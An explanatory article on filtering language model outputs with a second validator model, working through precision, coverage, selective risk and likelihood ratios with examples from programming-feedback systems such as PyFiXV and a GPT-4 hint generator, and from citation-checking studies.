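# Filtering language model outputs with a second model's checks: how precision is gained and coverage lost

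## Releasing some outputs and withholding others

Output filtering can make a system that generates text or code more dependable without retraining its main model. That model, the generator, produces an output for each request. A second model or group of models, the validator, checks the output, and the system releases it only if it passes. If it fails, the person who asked gets nothing, or waits for another attempt or for a human. Filtering raises the share of released outputs that are good but lowers the share of requests that get an output, so the practical question is how much reliability the system gains for each request it leaves unanswered.

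The best-documented cases come from programming education. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes one-sentence hints for students whose Python programs fail their tests. GPT-4 generated the hints and the weaker GPT-3.5 validated them. Both models are now old, and the results are of historical interest. In one example, a student had to merge two strings by alternating their letters, starting with the first string, but the student's program started with the second. GPT-4's hint was about how the program sliced the longer string, which had nothing to do with the bug.

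GPT-3.5 then simulated the student. It tried to repair the program ten times unaided and ten times with GPT-4's explanation of the bug. Eight of the unaided repairs passed the tests, and none of the aided ones did. The system withheld the hint and generated two more, which it also withheld because they were just as useless. In a second example, the student's program reversed a list in place and then compared the list with itself, so every word counted as a palindrome. The explanation raised the number of successful repairs from two in ten to six in ten, and the system released the hint.

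This kind of validator simulates a user by trying to use the output as its recipient would. The success or failure of each run provides a vote for or against release, and a threshold rule turns the votes into a decision.

On the 25 faulty programs in this dataset, GPT-4's unchecked hints were good 82% of the time, and every program got a hint. With the check and up to three attempts per program, 19 programs (76%) got a hint, and 18 of those hints (94.7%) were good. With so few hints, judging one differently would change the 94.7% figure by about five percentage points. A hint counted as good if a human rater found it correct, useful, easy to understand and not so detailed that it gave the fix away. The two raters agreed substantially but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.65).

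### Is a wrong hint worse than none?

Withholding an output makes sense if a bad output does more harm than no output. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which proposes an automated review of AI feedback, warns that errors can mislead students and reduce their trust in the tutor. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), Tiffany Li and colleagues planted errors in a statistics chatbot. The 177 participants had a textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting mistakes, but they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who encountered none.

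That experiment did not compare wrong help with no help. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues did so in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a randomized study of 252 people learning mathematics. Learners whose feedback was wrong every time still improved more than learners who got no feedback, although they were more confused and took longer. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors, which made them think harder. The study used identical questions in the tests before and after, and did not look at long-term effects.

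So the assumption needs checking for each use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) builds it into a system for judging scientific claims, which penalizes endorsing an unsupported claim most, rejecting a supported one less, and abstaining not at all. A tutoring system cannot treat abstaining as harmless, because a student without a hint is stuck until a human tutor steps in. Withholding makes most sense where recipients cannot easily spot a bad output and someone else can handle the unanswered requests.

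### Measuring a filter

Suppose a generator handles 100 requests and produces one output for each. People label 60 of the outputs good and 40 bad, so the good rate, *g*, is 60%. A validator then checks every output once, with these invented results:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Withheld | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose a model produces one output for each of 100 requests, and 60 of the outputs are good. The system releases 50 outputs, of which 48 are good. Coverage is the share of requests for which the system releases an output, here 50 of 100, or 50%. Precision is the share of released outputs that are good, here 48 of 50, or 96%. Selective risk is one minus precision, or 4%. Recall is the share of good outputs that the system releases, here 48 of 60, or 80%.

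The validator's true acceptance rate, *t*, is the probability that it accepts a good output, and its false acceptance rate, *f*, is the probability that it accepts a bad one. In the table, *t* is 48 of 60, or 80%, and *f* is 2 of 40, or 5%. Recall equals *t* here because each request gets one output and one check. The good rate, *t* and *f* together determine precision and coverage.

Coverage and recall both fall when a filter becomes stricter, but they have different denominators. Coverage is measured against all 100 requests, including the 40 for which the generator produced no good output, while recall is measured against only the 60 good outputs. An oracle filter, an imaginary validator whose verdicts always match the human labels, would release exactly those 60. Its precision and recall would both be 100%, but its coverage would be 60%. Any system that released more than 60 of these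 outputs would have to release some bad ones.

Coverage says little about how many good outputs a system withholds unless the generator's good rate is also known. If a generator produces 50 good outputs in 100 and its system releases exactly those, coverage is 50% and no good outputs are withheld. If another generator produces 90 good outputs in 100 and its system also releases 50, coverage is the same, but at least 40 good outputs are withheld. Better validation could recover those 40. In the first system, only a better generator or another attempt can raise coverage without releasing bad outputs.

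### From the reject option to the risk-coverage curve

The idea of withholding some outputs is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which were often corrupted by worn type and electrical noise. Such a machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow used statistical decision theory to decide when it should, either by assigning a loss to each outcome or by seeking the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's 1970 paper set out an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

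Chow's solutions required full knowledge of the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it must learn from examples. They described a selective classifier as a pair of functions: *f* predicts a label, and *g* decides whether to give it out. (This *f* and *g* are unrelated to the rates above.) When *g* is 1 for a released prediction and 0 for a withheld one, coverage is the average of *g*. Selective risk is the average loss on released predictions:

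risk = E[loss × *g*] / E[*g*]

Here E stands for the average over all inputs. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among released predictions.

El-Yaniv and Wiener plotted risk against coverage. Ordinary prediction is at one end of the plot, with full coverage and whatever risk comes with it. At the other end risk is zero, which a system can achieve trivially by rejecting everything. They proved that for some distributions of data, any learner that guarantees zero risk must reject every input, even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary.

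In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the approach to modern image classifiers. They gave each of a trained network's predictions a confidence score and released only those that scored at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold and recording coverage and risk at each step traces a risk-coverage curve. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, since only their order matters.

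One of their networks sorted small photographs into ten categories and misclassified about 6.5% of them at full coverage. The error rate fell to 4.9% at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90% and 0.9% at 79%. These figures imply diminishing returns. Roughly four in ten of the photographs withheld to reach 96% coverage had been misclassified, but as coverage fell from 90% to 79%, only about one in seven of those withheld had been, and the rest were correct predictions.

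A validator's score on a piece of text can do the same job. Suppose the validator in the table scores each output, and the 50 releases come from one threshold. A stricter threshold might release 30 outputs, all good, for 100% precision and 50% recall. A looser one might release 70, of which 56 are good, for 80% precision and 93% recall. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. To choose a threshold, a developer needs a calibration set, a batch of outputs that people have already labelled good or bad.

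### Comparing filters at the same coverage

A filter that can rank outputs can usually raise its precision by releasing fewer of them, so precision alone is a poor measure of the filter's quality. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but the second answers 72% of all questions correctly, against 4.95% for the first. Neither measure shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% precision if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

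The remedy is to compare selective risk at matched coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on the same kind of network using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One score was the network's highest output value for any category. The other was how much the result varied when the network was run repeatedly with some units switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two smaller image collections, the two scores performed almost identically.

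Zhang and colleagues also split risk at a fixed coverage *c* into its sources:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*

Here *r*₀ is the error rate before filtering, *A* is the net number of answers the method corrects divided by the number it releases, and *D* is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. A filter that doesn't change the text has *A* = 0. In the table above, *r*₀ is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *D* is 38 of 50, or 0.76. The selective risk is therefore 0.8 − 0.76 = 0.04, which matches the 4% calculated earlier. Withholding half the outputs at random would give *D* = 0.4 and a selective risk of 40%, the same as releasing everything.

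### A separate check or the generator's own confidence

A generator can also decline to answer without a validator. Zhang and colleagues used their formula to compare the two approaches on factual questions. They tested TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and scoring abstentions as zero. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions fell on questions that the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for an outside filter that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied. TruthRL still had the lower risk, because training had also improved its answers. But its coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, whereas a filter's operator can adjust coverage by changing the threshold. The confidence scores for the outside filters in these experiments came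 from the answering model itself, so the result supports keeping the decision to abstain separate more than it supports using a second model.

Training a model to judge its own competence can also weaken its performance. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Untrained models tended to overestimate their competence. Fine-tuning on only "solve" or "delegate" labels left the models with about a third of their original mathematical performance on average. Reinforcement learning preserved almost all of it, so the damage is avoidable, but a separate validator avoids the risk entirely because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

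Keeping the checker separate from the predictor has been a standard design for some time. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes a stand-alone rejector that works with any predictor. Developers can add it to an existing system, and it makes clear why a prediction was released or withheld. However, it often cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. The survey's rejector usually screens inputs before the predictor sees them, whereas a validator has more information because it runs after the generator and can read the finished output.

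Access to the output matters most for open-ended text. In a multiple-choice test like those in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model can score every option and compare the scores, but a hint has no such list of options. Two good hints may share hardly a word, so a low probability for either may reflect only the number of ways to phrase it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) cites this spread of probability over many possible completions as one reason confidence is harder to calibrate in generative models. According to *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), most work on uncertainty in text generation has dealt with outputs of a few words at most. That paper also proposes replacing doubtful details in a long text with vaguer statements that the system can support, instead of withholding the whole text.

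A separate check can examine what the output does. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. A verifier that compared the question with the query's computation predicted correctness better than agreement among repeated samples did. Asking the generator to reflect on its own query barely improved accuracy and left the generator severely overconfident. Hints are harder to check than queries because they can't be run, but a simulated user can read the explanation behind a hint and write a program, which existing tests can then check. Phung and colleagues' system could therefore reject the hint about slicing strings without a correct hint to compare it with.

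## How the validator's error rates determine precision and coverage

Any validator will reject some good outputs and accept some bad ones. A worked example shows what these errors do to precision and coverage.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 requests with one output each and has a good rate *g* of 80%, so it produces 800 good outputs and 200 bad ones. The validator has a true acceptance rate *t* of 90% and a false acceptance rate *f* of 30%. It therefore accepts 720 of the good outputs and 60 of the bad ones. The system releases 780 outputs, for a coverage of 78%, and 720 of them are good, for a precision of 92.3%. In general:

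coverage = *gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*

precision = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

Here *gt* is the share of requests that get a good output, and (1 − *g*)*f* is the share that get a bad one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the coverage formula in reverse, to estimate a generator's good rate from how often validators accept its outputs. Each of 14 language models judged the programming feedback that each model wrote. Human labels for a few of the generators, combined with the acceptance rates, made it possible to estimate the good rates of the others.

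The effect of a filter is easier to see in odds, the number of good outputs for each bad one. Dividing the good releases by the bad ones gives:

odds that a released output is good = *g*/(1 − *g*) × *t*/*f*

The generator in the example starts with odds of 4 to 1. The ratio *t*/*f* is 3, so the filter triples the odds to 12 to 1, which gives a precision of 12/13, or 92.3%. Doctors use the same calculation to interpret a positive test result. They call *t*/*f* the positive likelihood ratio, as Habibzadeh (2025) explains in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*.

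A filter raises precision only if *t* is greater than *f*. If the two are equal, the filter withholds outputs at random, which lowers coverage without changing precision. If *t* is smaller than *f*, precision is lower than it would be without the filter.

The odds also show how good a validator has to be. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the odds start at 4 to 1, the validator needs a *t*/*f* of at least 4.75, so if it accepts 90% of good outputs, it can accept at most about 19% of bad ones. If the odds start even, it needs a ratio of at least 19, so with the same 90% acceptance of good outputs, it can accept less than 5% of bad ones.

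### The same validator with a different generator

The validator in the example would give quite different results with a weaker or stronger generator, even if *t* and *f* stayed the same:

| Good rate | Coverage | Precision | Gain in precision | Good outputs withheld per bad output stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 25 points | 0.14 |
| 80% | 78% | 92.3% | 12.3 points | 0.57 |
| 95% | 87% | 98.3% | 3.3 points | 2.7 |

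With the weakest generator, the filter adds 25 points of precision and loses one good output for every seven bad ones it stops. With the strongest, it adds about three points and loses more good outputs than it stops bad ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between precision and the good rate the verifier gain. In terms of the error rates, it works out as:

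gain = *g*(1 − *g*)(*t* − *f*) / coverage

The gain in precision can never exceed 1 − *g*, because precision cannot exceed 1. If a team upgrades its generator, a filter it once needed may therefore end up withholding mostly correct outputs.

Citation checking shows how much precision can depend on the starting odds. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Precision here is the share of flagged references that are fake. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the fake references and 15.4% of the genuine ones, a ratio of 5.9. If 30% of references were fake, 71.6% of its flags would be correct. If 2% were fake, which the researchers consider realistic for conference submissions, only 10.7% of its flags would be correct.

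The ranking of the tools hardly depends on how common fakes are, because the same starting odds multiply every tool's ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate. A low false-alarm rate alone is not enough to rank a tool first. A tool that only looked up each reference's digital identifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of genuine references, the lowest figure of any tool. But it caught only 21.8% of the fakes, so if 2% of references were fake, its flags would be correct 9.4% of the time, less often than those of Claude Opus 4.7.

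The analysis so far assumes that *t* and *f* stay fixed when the generator changes. Jain and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a strong one. There is good evidence that a better generator can raise *f*, because its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the fake references written by GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer references outright and more often corrupted the details of real ones.

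Fixed software tests have the same weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using a basic set of tests as the validator and a more thorough set as the standard for correctness. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to show the opposite on the same kind of task, with weaker models having the higher "false positive" rate. But that rate is the share of bad programs among those that passed, which is selective risk rather than *f*. Both findings can be true. Suppose the basic tests accept every good program, and 10% of the weak generator's programs and 90% of the strong generator's are good. With *f* at 1.5%, the weak generator's precision is 88%. With *f*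 at 31%, the strong generator's precision is still 97%, because it produces so few bad programs.

The false acceptance rate can also depend on how the two models are related. Lu and colleagues found that models that were good at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Developers should therefore measure *t* and *f* again whenever they change the generator. If the validator gives a score, adjusting the threshold may reverse a rise in false acceptances. Iyengar found that, at the same threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. When he set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

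### Good outputs lost for each bad one stopped

With the original generator, the validator stops 140 bad outputs and withholds 80 good ones, or four good outputs for every seven bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad output does.

Suppose the developer makes the same validator stricter, so that *t* falls to 60% and *f* to 5%. The system releases 480 good outputs and 10 bad ones. Coverage is 49% and precision is 98%. The ratio *t*/*f* has risen from 3 to 12, so the odds that a released output is good are 48 to 1.

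The strict setting withholds 320 good outputs and stops 190 bad ones, about 1.7 good outputs for each bad one. The lenient setting already withholds 80 of those good outputs and stops 140 of the bad ones. Moving from lenient to strict therefore withholds another 240 good outputs to stop another 50 bad ones, or 4.8 for each. Of the 290 additional outputs removed, 83% are good, a slightly higher share than in the generator's unfiltered output.

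If withholding an output counts as neither a benefit nor a harm, the change is worthwhile only if a bad output does more than 4.8 times as much harm as a good one does good. Stroebl and colleagues weighed outcomes for code in this way, giving each correct program a value of 1, each unanswered request a value of 0, and each faulty program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy for a weak generator was to release nothing.

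If an unanswered request is as bad as a wrong answer, the relevant measure is the share of requests that get a good output. With one attempt per request, this share is *gt*, which cannot exceed *g*. In an example from Iyengar, a model agent wrote patches for real programming issues and another model judged them. Releasing every patch resolved 32.5% of the issues. Releasing only those the judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct resolved 25.1%, because the judge also rejected correct patches and the agent had no second try.

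### When a stricter threshold raises precision

Tightening a threshold removes some outputs that the system would otherwise have released. Precision rises if a smaller share of the removed outputs is good than of all the outputs released before the change. In the example, 83% of the removed outputs were good and the lenient system's precision was 92.3%, so removing them raised precision.

Tightening the threshold raises precision only if *f* falls by a larger factor than *t*. Here *f* fell to a sixth of its former value and *t* to two thirds. On a graph with *f* along the bottom and *t* up the side, each threshold is a point, and the line from the bottom-left corner to that point has slope *t*/*f*, as Habibzadeh notes. Tightening moves the point down and to the left, and precision rises only if the line gets steeper. For that to happen, the validator's score must rank good outputs above bad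 ones, including among the outputs it scores highly.

Developers often rescale confidence scores so that outputs scored at 80% are correct about 80% of the time. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that this does little to improve the trade-off between precision and coverage, because it rarely changes how the outputs are ranked. To improve the trade-off, the validator needs information that changes the ranking.

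Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, used a program to check 2,376 chains of reasoning about whether a causal effect exceeded a given threshold. The program gave 585 of them its top score, but 51 of those had reached the wrong answer. In 45 of these, the effect was too close to the threshold for the program's numerical tolerance. In the other six, the reasoning had adjusted for the cause under study, which is invalid. A stricter certificate rules out both situations, and no wrong answer passed it, but it also rejects correct answers when the effect is that close to the threshold.

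More checking does not always improve *t*/*f*. On competition mathematics problems, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen model judge with the majority verdict of nine calls. The majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. Because *f* rose proportionally more than *t*, *t*/*f* fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. Many of the wrong answers fooled most of the judges, so the extra calls mainly repeated the same mistakes.

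Abstaining may not help either. Kim and colleagues built a citation checker, bibtex-updater, which looks references up in databases and could not decide on 14% of them. When the researchers counted the undecided references as genuine, the tool wrongly flagged 5.1% of all genuine references. When they left the undecided ones out, it wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. The abstentions did not reduce the number of false flags, because the tool had not flagged any of the undecided references. Leaving them out only reduced the number of genuine references, which raised the rate.

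But the same abstentions would help a system that releases references the tool considers genuine. The test set had 513 genuine references and 606 fakes. The published rates imply a precision of about 82% if the system released both the approved and the undecided references, and about 99% if it released only the approved ones. The curve for one kind of error can therefore stay flat while the other kind falls sharply, so developers need to measure the error that their own system would pass on.

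DeepSeek-V3.2's curve was flat for a different reason. Its confidence was a poor predictor of its mistakes. It wrongly flagged 70.2% of genuine references when it judged all of them, and 69.9% after the researchers set aside the tenth it was least confident about. It rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine reference only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 90% of the time, and setting aside the least confident tenth cut its false flags from 15.4% to 9.8%.

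### The highest coverage a filter can reach

Even an oracle filter cannot release good outputs that the generator never produced. If a system has coverage *c* and precision *P*, the share of requests that get a good output is *c* × *P*. With one attempt per request, that share cannot exceed *g*, so for any target precision above the good rate:

coverage ≤ *g*/*P*

Rabanser and Papernot express the same limit as the precision possible at a given coverage *c*. If *g* is the share of outputs that are correct, a perfect ranking gives 100% precision until coverage reaches *g*, and a precision of *g*/*c* after that.

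If 80% of a generator's outputs are good and the precision target is 95%, coverage can be at most 84%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the oracle would release all 800 good ones and could release 42 bad ones without missing the target. If only 50% of the outputs are good, the limit is 53%, so no validator can achieve 95% precision on 70% of requests with a single attempt at each.

The limit also helps to locate a system's losses. Since precision is *gt* divided by coverage, a real filter's coverage is exactly *t* times the oracle's coverage at the same precision:

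coverage = *t* × *g*/*P*

The lenient setting covers 78% of requests, compared with an oracle limit of 86.7% at the same precision. The strict setting covers 49%, compared with a limit of 81.7%. Most of the strict system's unanswered requests are therefore due to validator errors, and a better validator could recover many of them. It may not recover them all, because the limit assumes a perfect judge could separate all good outputs from bad ones, and part of the gap will remain where human raters disagree about what counts as good.

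### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a validator

Developers often summarize a validator by its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct:

accuracy = *gt* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*)

In the running example, the validator is 86% accurate at the lenient setting and 67% accurate at the strict setting. A validator that accepted everything would be 80% accurate. The strict setting is therefore less accurate than using no filter, even though it raises precision from 80% to 98%. Accuracy weights both errors equally, but for a developer who wants high precision, accepting a bad output is worse than rejecting a good one.

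Accuracy becomes a worse measure of a validator as bad outputs become rarer. In the programming feedback that Jain and colleagues studied, only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a validator that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate. Most of the models they tested accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but rejected no more than 25% of the invalid. A validator with exactly those rates would be 91% accurate but would raise precision only from 92.5% to 94%.

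Measuring *t* and *f* separately avoids this, but *f* is hard to measure when bad outputs are rare. If people label 200 randomly chosen outputs and 7.5% are bad, the estimate of *f* is based on 15 outputs, and a different verdict on one of them changes the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

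## Testing an output on a simulated user

A good explanation of a mistake should make its reader more likely to correct the mistake. This can be tested on a simulated user before any person reads the explanation.

Researchers used this idea to evaluate explanations of models' behaviour before anyone used it to filter hints. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measures how much an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's output. The simulator makes one prediction with the explanation and one without it:

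effect = *s*₁ − *s*₀

Here *s*₁ is 1 if the prediction with the explanation is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *s*₀ is the same for the prediction without it. If a simulator is right 60% of the time with explanations and 20% of the time without them, the average effect is 0.4. Subtracting *s*₀ avoids crediting the explanation when the simulator can guess the output from the input alone, which it often can.

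An explanation can also raise the score by stating the output. The paper therefore groups explanations by whether they give away the output, averages the effect within each group, and takes the mean of the two averages. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) deals with the same problem by letting a student model learn from explanations during training but withholding them during testing.

### Reproducing a repair from its explanation

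In *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models*, Phung, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) used the idea to decide which outputs to release. Their system, PyFiXV, helps students whose Python programs contain syntax errors, which stop a program from running. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, both generates the feedback and simulates the student.

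Codex first makes ten attempts to repair the faulty program. PyFiXV discards those that still contain syntax errors and keeps the one that changes the fewest tokens (words and symbols) of the student's program. Codex then explains the error and the fix, guided by three examples of human experts explaining similar errors. Next, Codex gets only the faulty program and the explanation and makes ten more attempts at the repair. PyFiXV counts the attempts that match the chosen repair, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. If the count reaches a threshold, which the researchers set on a calibration set, the student receives the repair and the explanation.

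One student's program had a stray comma after a multiplication sign. Codex removed the comma but wrongly attributed the error to missing quotation marks around a string. Anyone who followed that explanation would have changed the wrong part of the program. PyFiXV withheld the feedback, even though the repair was correct.

The researchers tested PyFiXV on two sets of 240 programs. One set contained Python 2 programs that students wrote in TigerJython, a learning environment. The other contained Python 3 programs from Codeforces, a competition website, written for contests held after Codex's training data ended. Feedback counted as good if the repair worked and made few changes, and the explanation was complete, correct and easy to understand. Two experts rated 100 items to establish the criteria (kappa was 0.72). One expert then rated the feedback for the main results without knowing which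 version of the system had produced it.

| Filter | TigerJython precision | TigerJython coverage | Codeforces precision | Codeforces coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 92.5% | 55.2% | 98.8% |
| Length of explanation | 48.6% | 30.8% | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| Simulated student | 76.0% | 31.2% | 72.4% | 64.2% |
| Oracle | 76.1% | 47.1% | 72.8% | 75.0% |

Coverage is below 100% even without a filter because Codex could not repair every program. The length filter, a baseline that withholds long explanations, had almost the same coverage as the simulated student on TigerJython but much lower precision, so the simulated repairs carried information that length did not.

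By these percentages, TigerJython students would have received about 86 good pieces of feedback and 136 bad ones without a filter. PyFiXV released about 57 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones, so its true acceptance rate *t* was about 66% and its false acceptance rate *f* was about 13%. On Codeforces it released about 111 of 131 good ones and 43 of 106 bad ones, so *t* was about 85% and *f* about 40%. The ratio *t*/*f* was about 5 on TigerJython and 2 on Codeforces. The researchers aimed for at least 70% precision on both sets, and TigerJython needed a stricter filter because more of its feedback was bad.

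The oracle's coverage agrees with the limit *g*/*P* derived earlier. On TigerJython, Codex produced feedback for 92.5% of programs and 38.9% of that feedback was good, so 36.0% of all programs had good feedback. Dividing by the oracle's precision of 76.1% gives a limit of 47.3%, and the coverage in the table is 47.1%. For Codeforces, the same calculation gives 74.9%, and the coverage is 75.0%.

At that precision, then, no filter could have covered half of the TigerJython programs. PyFiXV reached about two thirds of the oracle's coverage on TigerJython and 86% of it on Codeforces. Most of the missing coverage on TigerJython was due to the generator, whose feedback improved greatly when the prompt included the experts' examples. Without them, 0.9% of the unfiltered TigerJython feedback was good. Three randomly chosen examples raised this to 21.6%, and three examples of similar errors raised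 it to 38.9%.

PyFiXV has two limitations as a test of explanations. It never tries the repair without the explanation, so a poor explanation may pass if the error is obvious enough for Codex to fix unaided. It also requires a repair to match the original one. This is reasonable for a missing bracket, which has one natural fix, but a mistake in a program's logic can have many fixes.

### Comparing repairs with and without the explanation

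Phung and colleagues addressed both limitations in GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val, the hint system whose simulated students rejected the hint about slicing strings. The system first runs the student's program on the exercise's tests and records the first failure. GPT-4 then writes ten repaired versions, and the system keeps the one with the fewest changes among those that pass every test. GPT-4 uses the failed test and the repair to write a detailed explanation of the bugs and their fixes, followed by a one-sentence hint.

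As in the earlier examples, GPT-3.5 then attempts the repair with and without the explanation. An attempt succeeds if the repaired program passes all the tests, whether or not it resembles GPT-4's version. The system releases the hint if GPT-3.5 has at least as many successes with the explanation as without it, and if either the number of successes with the explanation or the improvement is large enough. Otherwise, the system starts again.

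The simulated students read the explanation, but the real student receives only the hint. The test therefore works only if good explanations come with good hints, and they mostly did. In the unfiltered output for one set of programs, 82% of the hints were good, 82% of the explanations were correct, and 80% of the outputs had both. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the hint instead of the explanation, precision on those programs fell from 94.7% to 89.3% and coverage from 76% to 56%. They attribute these drops to the explanation being more detailed and so affecting the repairs more.

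The prompt for the aided repairs also tells GPT-3.5 to reply "Explanation is bad." and stop if anything in the explanation is incorrect or too confusing. A run that stops produces no program, so it cannot count as a success. The test result therefore depends on GPT-3.5's judgement of the explanation as well as its ability to repair the program with it. For the string-merging program, no aided repair succeeded in any of the three attempts. The counts do not show whether the explanations misled GPT-3.5 or it refused to use them.

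The two prompts also differ in their instructions. Only the unaided prompt includes a request to make as few changes as possible, and only the aided one includes a warning that the program may contain further bugs. Some of the difference in success could therefore come from these instructions. A cleaner comparison would keep the instructions the same and vary only whether the explanation is included.

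### What the filter did to 79 hints

The researchers tested the system on 79 faulty programs: 25 for five basic algorithm exercises, 24 for an exercise on regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and 30 for a data analysis exercise about chickenpox in vaccinated children. Human raters used the four-part rubric described earlier. Coverage in this table is 100% unless stated otherwise.

| Source of hints | Precision, algorithms | Precision, regular expressions | Precision, data analysis |
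|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the exercise and program only | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 with a failed test and a repair added | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with simulated students | 94.7% (coverage 76.0%) | 97.6% (coverage 87.5%) | 95.5% (coverage 73.3%) |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

These percentages come from counts averaged over two raters. With the failed test and the repair in its prompt but no filter, GPT-4 gave 70.5 good hints and 8.5 bad ones. The filtered system gave 59.5 good hints and 2.5 bad ones, so about six fewer bad hints and about 11 fewer good ones reached students.

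The trade-off was most favourable for the algorithm exercises, where the filtered system gave 3.5 fewer bad hints and 2.5 fewer good ones. For data analysis, it gave one fewer bad hint and seven fewer good ones. Without the filter, 93.3% of GPT-4's data analysis hints were good, so there were few bad ones to remove.

Adding the failed test and the repair to the prompt was a better tradeoff than filtering. It turned about ten bad hints into good ones and left coverage at 100%. A developer with a working test suite should probably try this before adding a validator.

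Phung and colleagues report that the filtered system differed significantly from each alternative (p ≤ 0.0001), but their test combined precision and coverage. The alternatives never withheld a hint, so the drop in coverage alone could have produced a significant result. The evidence that precision rose is weaker, especially for data analysis, where it rose by about two percentage points on 22 released hints.

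The comparison with human tutors also needs care. The filtered system's hints were at least as good as the tutors', but the system gave no hint for 17 of the 79 programs, and those may have been the harder ones. The tutors answered every request and gave about 72 good hints. The two tutors also rated the hints, although neither rated their own.

### Trying out new exercises

Exercises are easier than hints to test on a simulated student, because the simulated student can use an exercise as a real student would, by solving it. *Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents* (Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues, 2025) presents PyTaskSyn, which writes Python exercises that practise given concepts within a given theme. Each exercise has a description for the student and hidden tests that check the student's program.

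GPT-4o writes the description, the tests and a solution. If the solution fails the tests, PyTaskSyn discards the exercise. Otherwise GPT-4o, acting as a tutor, reads the exercise and its tests and writes its own solution. This solution must pass every test, and the tests must run every line of it. The tutor also judges whether the exercise fits the theme and requires all the concepts.

Next, 20 simulated students, all runs of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, try to solve the exercise from the description alone. At least half must pass the tests. If the exercise fails any check, PyTaskSyn writes another, up to a set number of attempts.

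Two experts rated 250 exercises, ten for each of 25 combinations of theme and concepts, and agreed closely on overall quality (kappa 0.8). With up to ten attempts per request, PyTaskSyn supplied an exercise for 21 of the 25 combinations (84.0%), with a precision of 87.3%. On average, only one to three of every ten exercises passed, so this coverage depended on repeated generation.

The experts' answers to three narrower questions show what each check contributed. The figures are the share of accepted exercises that met each requirement:

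| Check | Tests correct and thorough | Fits theme and concepts | Description comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 78% | 87% |
| Generator's own solution passes | 77% | 76% | 85% |
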